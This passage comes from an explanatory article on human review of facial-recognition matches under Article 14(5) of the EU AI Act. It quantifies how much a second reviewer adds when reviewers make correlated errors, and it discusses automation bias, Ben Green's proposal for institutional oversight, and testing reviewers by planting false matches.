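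The stricter setting is therefore much safer overall, even though the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors. It also makes the reviewer less valuable, since the reviewer stops only 79 false matches, compared with about 9,100 under the looser setting. As with the software that drafts insurance claims, people have less reason to check a more accurate system, and here the remaining errors are also harder to find.

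### What a second reviewer would add

The effect of a second reviewer depends on how often two people miss the same false match, which Edakoth and colleagues did not measure because they tested people individually. The next table uses a miss rate of 20%, for the strictest setting, and a wrongful rejection rate of 33%. An identification goes ahead only if both reviewers confirm it, as Article 14(5) requires.

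| Reviewers | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 33% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4% | 55% |
| Two, with identical errors | 20% | 33% |

Keeping the reviewers apart doesn't make their errors independent, because some pairs of faces are harder than others. Suppose one false match in five shows near-doubles who fool 80% of reviewers, while the other four fool only 5%. A single reviewer misses 20% of the false matches on average, and two reviewers working separately both miss 13%, because most of the near-doubles fool them both. Requiring that matches be "separately verified" can prevent one reviewer from influencing the other, but both may still miss the same false match because their eyesight is similar or the photographs are poor.

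The table also shows that, if the reviewers' errors are independent, a second veto raises the share of true matches rejected from 33% to 55%. If 1% of the matches proposed by the system are false, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is more than about 137 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If 10% are false, the threshold falls to about 12 times. These figures leave out the reviewers' time.

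Whether those ratios are too high depends on what happens after a rejection. Letting one banned fan into a stadium may do little harm compared with detaining an innocent person, but wrongly rejecting a match in a search for a missing child could be very harmful. Article 14(5) requires two confirmations in both cases, though it allows an organisation to act on other evidence.

The rejection rates would probably be lower in real use. The researchers chose true matches with low similarity scores, and three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". In a system that is usually right, reviewers would see mostly true matches and might become too willing to confirm matches. The volunteers also did not know what the algorithm had decided, whereas a real reviewer usually does. Edakoth and colleagues expect that knowing the algorithm's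 decision could make people less likely to spot false matches.

The experiment also differs from the systems that Article 14(5) covers. The volunteers compared one photograph with another, as a border officer does with a passport. The Act's definition of remote biometric identification excludes such one-to-one checks and covers searches through a database. These searches can turn up more lookalikes because they compare more faces. But the Act also requires trained reviewers, who would probably do better than the volunteers.

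### What the organisation can do

The choice of algorithm may matter as much as a second reviewer in reducing false matches. In the strictest range, the published results imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the fourth, although all four had similar accuracy on their own. Edakoth and colleagues therefore suggest that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces, so a buyer would need a larger test before relying on the difference.

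According to the European Commission page, Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These conditions make good checking possible, but they don't give anyone a reason to spend three minutes on a match that is almost certainly right.

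Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that regulators should stop relying mainly on individual reviewers. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people often can't catch errors as well as the policies require. Such policies can also create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for a bad system. Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

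The false sense of security is a form of Sagan's overcompensation. In the example with near-doubles, a second reviewer cuts the share of false matches that get through from 20% to 13%. If the organisation feels safer and scans 60% more people as a result, more false matches get through than before.

Under institutional oversight, an agency that wants to use a system has a reason to present favourable evidence, and a test run before launch may not reflect how reviewers behave after months of routine work. Someone also still has to catch individual errors. Green's proposal is therefore more convincing as a condition for using human reviewers than as a replacement for them.

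For Article 14(5), the most useful evidence would be the share of false matches that both reviewers confirm. An organisation could measure this by planting false matches, much as Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If it planted 200 and each reviewer missed 20%, both would miss about 8 of the same matches if their errors were independent. If they both missed 26, as in the example with near-doubles, the organisation would know that the second confirmation was worth much less than it seemed. Including known true matches in the test would also identify reviewers who reject everything.
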